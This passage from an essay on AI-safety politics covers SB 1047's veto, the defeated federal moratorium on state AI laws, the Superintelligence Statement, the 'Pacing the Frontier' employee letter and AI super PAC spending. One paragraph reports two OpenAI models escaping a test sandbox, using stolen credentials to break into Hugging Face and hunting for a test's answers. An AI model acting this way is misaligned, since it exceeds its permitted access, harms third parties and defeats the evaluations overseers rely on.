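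| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it | Could sign only if they worked for an AI company | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

### SB 1047 and its unusual supporters

In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It was the stricter predecessor of SB 53 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess their models and determine that they did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024). They would also have had to keep the ability to switch off models they directly controlled and send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for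 harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

These duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon that a model helped to create or use;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
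- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The first two are mainly misuse. The third could be misuse or misalignment, like the similar item in SB 53. The definition did not mention extinction or a model escaping its developer, although supporters and opponents often argued as if the bill were about rogue superintelligence.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the centre behind the extinction statement, sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigned on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The actors had gone on strike the year before, partly to stop studios from replacing them with digital copies, so they were already fighting a present harm. They could back a bill on bioweapons without changing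 their minds about which danger mattered most.

None of the leading AI ethics critics seems to have campaigned for the bill. It included liability, which they had wanted since 2023, but only for disasters. A company whose model rejected thousands of disabled job applicants would not have been liable under it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did several well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers, because companies would stop giving their models away if they might be held responsible for what strangers did with them. The amended bill partly met this objection by no longer requiring developers to shut down copies outside their control, but developers could still worry about being sued over a model that somebody else had modified. This dispute was about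 openness, which had divided people who feared terrorists from people who feared monopolies since 2023.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while a big one would face strict rules even for its most basic functions. He wanted lawmakers to consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

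Those are the tests that someone worried about present harm would choose, and the EU's AI Act uses similar ones. Newsom also pointed out that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks", and his examples of current risks included deepfakes, privacy and disruption at work. He was therefore using the present-harms framing to reject a law about catastrophe, which is the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

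Newsom's stated reason for the veto may not have been the decisive one. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out developers by size and computing power. SB 53 differed more significantly by dropping most of the provisions that could have cost the companies money. Near the start of his veto message, Newsom mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several of the biggest had opposed the bill he vetoed.

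### A common enemy in the Senate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version pressured states by attaching the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The libertarian magazine counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed.

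Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against it in the House. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in The New York Times that it was too blunt because AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban. Kak had complained in 2023 that industry leaders were deciding who counted as an expert, but now she and one of those leaders opposed the same measure.

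People could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what was wrong with AI, because a ten-year bar would have blocked a state law on bioweapons as well as one on biased hiring. The Markup (2025) reported that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, accused the moratorium's supporters of wanting to "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires", in a statement carried by Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell talked about robocalls and consumer protection. These arguments were mostly about present harm and states' rights, and had little to do with extinction.

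Senator Ted Cruz nearly succeeded in an attempt to divide the opposition. He offered Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children's online safety and consumer privacy, a five-year moratorium that exempted certain state laws, and she accepted. Had the deal survived, people whose laws were exempt could have stopped opposing the moratorium, leaving fewer defenders for a state law on catastrophic risk. Cantwell called the new version "Section 230 on steroids", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, meaning a still stronger shield against lawsuits. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision.

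The Senate passed their amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. That margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had clearly lost. But it was still a victory, and state legislators could go on to pass laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach the measure to, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed again, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, a threat similar to the one the Senate had just voted down.

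Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers what happened next. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, opposed each step and argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to cancel state laws. By late November none of these efforts had become a statute.

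In June 2026 both sides objected to the draft Great American AI Act, though for different reasons. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required twice-yearly audits of the biggest AI companies. Labour unions and consumer advocates attacked it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group, which might have accepted the trade and left the ethics critics to defend state laws alone, complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November Representative Lori Trahan had changed the frontier part of the plan so that a federal law would set a minimum and states could keep anything stricter.

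It is much easier to hold together an alliance against a bill than one in favour of it. Kak and Amodei could both oppose the moratorium without discussing how states should use the freedom they kept. When Colorado used that freedom to regulate discrimination, many of the people who had defended the states did not defend Colorado, and it backed down.

### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter much shorter than its 2023 one. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

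The institute seems to have learned from both texts of 2023. Like the pause letter, the statement demands that companies stop something, but it applies only to systems that do not yet exist, so nobody had to switch off a product or halt the next ordinary model. Like the extinction statement, it leaves the cause open. Signatories could pick any of the concerns listed in its preamble, which range from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity to national security and extinction.

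The signatories were as varied as the concerns. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed alongside Bannon and Steve Wozniak (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. The institute later reported a total of 134,015 signatures. About 5,000 of the first 71,390 came through Ekō, which campaigns against corporate power, so the text attracted some people whose main objection was to the companies.

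The heads of the leading AI laboratories did not sign the call for a prohibition, although three of them had signed the extinction statement. Several were openly trying to build what would be prohibited.

The AI ethics critics refused for a different reason. The statement assumes that companies might really build superintelligence within a decade, which Bender and Gebru thought was marketing. Its demand for public consent should have suited the critics, since Sarah Myers West had asked for much the same thing that summer. Its preamble also lists civil liberties, but that could not win Gebru over because she rejected the idea of superintelligence itself. In September 2026 she was still arguing that stories of extinction can distract from present harms and the people responsible for them, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026).

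This complicates the idea that silence about the cause brings people together. It brought left and right together because Bannon and Rice had no settled positions on the technology to defend, but it did not win over people who objected to the forecast.

Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", The Daily Beast reported. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and nobody explained how a government would measure scientific consensus or public buy-in. Some signatories could therefore read the proposal as a permanent ban and others as a safety test. No government had adopted the prohibition by December 2026.

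In March 2026 the institute tried again with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warned about replacing people "in ever more roles" and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Apart from the word "pro-human", the AI Now Institute could have used the same language.

### What the companies' employees left out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They found an unknown weakness that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was a clear case of misalignment,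 and it harmed a real company.

About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says the companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". No company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

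The extinction statement named the worst outcome but gave no mechanism or remedy. *Pacing the Frontier* describes how things could go wrong and asks for something fairly specific, but doesn't mention extinction or say what an uncontrolled system might do to anybody.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that leaving out "the full nature or scope of the existential threats" was one of its cleverest moves, because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks". The word "pace" also made signing easier, because it committed signatories to less than "pause" or "stop" would have.

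Nate Soares, who had signed both 2023 texts, thought the letter was progress but "softpedaling". He wrote that an outsider would take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape and hack a company, while many signatories meant machines that could eventually replace humanity. He would have preferred the letter to ask for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

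Soares had a good point about candour, and Bruce Schneier's experience in 2023 supports him. If signatories and readers understand a text differently, somebody will be surprised later. But the employees ran less of this risk than the signatories of the extinction statement, because *Pacing the Frontier* contained a request, and a minister who read it would at least know what to start building.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Two Google researchers who signed, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, had also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter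 as companies, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Still, only a small minority of employees signed. An estimate quoted by Mowshowitz put the share at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Many of the others had only just heard of the letter, so the low share doesn't mean that they disagreed with it.

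Seventy people left public comments, and these cover a wider range than the letter does:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried about "model misuse and misalignment" and thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- Jason Bohrer of Meta listed cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (with explosives added) and loss of control.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment, and wanted binding regulation immediately.
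- Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was against regulatory capture.

Surraco's list would have fitted in a statement by the AI ethics critics. Most of the critics could not sign the letter, because it was for employees of AI companies and they worked at universities and non-profits, so their absence is not evidence of what they thought of it. The signatory closest to them is Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher who has written extensively about the social harms of language models and who called for assurances on "the technology serving the public interest", but she did not publicly oppose the 2023 texts.

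The reaction of David Karpf, a political communication scholar and longstanding critic of the technology industry, is a better guide. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay in support of pacing, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race could make the harms of AI worse and was glad that Amodei had said so. But he did not trust the industry to restrain itself, and remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The two men agreed more about the danger than critics and executives had in 2023, but disagreed about as much over who should be in charge.

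An earlier letter by current and former AI company employees had been much more explicit. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed, in a single sentence, the present harm of "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", then manipulation and misinformation, and finally loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It got 13 signatures to the later letter's 1,134, but the comparison is unfair because the signatories were asking for whistleblower protection and openly criticising their employers. By 2026 the employers agreed with the letter.

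*Pacing the Frontier* does not fit neatly with the theory that misalignment divides people and misuse unites them. The only danger it states is that people will fail to control AI, and it brought together companies that agreed on very little. In the same month, other people in the industry published a letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Amodei answered with warnings about authoritarian governments and about people using models for "cyberattacks or biological attacks". Here the misuse framing kept Anthropic apart from its competitors, because people who agree that terrorists are bad can still disagree sharply about whether fear of them justifies keeping a model closed.

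State legislators had also become more willing to talk about misalignment. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which warned of AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" and of models "going rogue". Two years earlier, SB 1047's author had needed to persuade people that such things could happen.

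### "Doomers", regulatory capture and campaign money

The backlash against AI safety began well before these later campaigns. On 11 February 2025, at a successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that when a big incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

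Sacks used both of the opponents' favourite terms. In August 2025 he said that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because AI had not advanced as suddenly as some had predicted. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". AI ethics critics had made nearly the same accusation against Altman in 2023, but they wanted stricter rules for the companies, while Sacks wanted fewer rules.

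The charge of regulatory capture, that leading AI companies wanted costly safety laws to keep out competitors, fits the record poorly. SB 1047 could have served that purpose, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic, the company Sacks accused, was a partial exception, and the charge is most plausible in its case. It eventually concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it later supported SB 53.

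The extinction statement, signed by company heads, gave opponents an easy target, but it doesn't explain all of their opposition. They also fought laws that had nothing to do with extinction. The moratorium would have blocked state rules on deepfakes and hiring. A company owned by Elon Musk, who had publicly supported SB 1047, sued to stop Colorado's law on discrimination, which covers decisions such as loan applications. Trump's Justice Department sued Colorado as well.

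A bill's cost to companies predicts their opposition better than its framing does. SB 1047 and Colorado's first law were framed differently, but both threatened developers with liability, and both failed. SB 53 was framed much like SB 1047, with a little more about loss of control, and it passed after Wiener had removed most of the expense. The extinction framing mainly gave opponents a name to use. It may also have done some damage of its own, because it let Vance make safety sound hysterical, which would have been harder to do with wrongful arrests. No experiment separates the effect of cost from that of framing.

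The industry's political spending followed the same pattern. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The firm's head of government affairs said bad policy would risk "ceding the future of AI", according to Fortune (2025). The network's stated mission, quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026), was to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead. Neither explanation mentions doomers. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

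Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that the network spent $8 million against him, while groups in favour of AI safety, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. The Intercept's analysis of official records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), gives a lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. One of Bores's supporters complained that the network's leaflets accused him of secretly working for the AI industry. If so, the network's strategists thought Manhattan voters disliked AI companies more than they disliked doomers.

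Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He made the super PACs' money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the congressional elections, and most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI groups' biggest bet in the November general election, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they supported (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans lost control of the House that night, so many of those candidates would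 probably have lost whatever they thought about AI. Public First, the rival network that supports regulation, therefore gave its own side too much credit when it called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".
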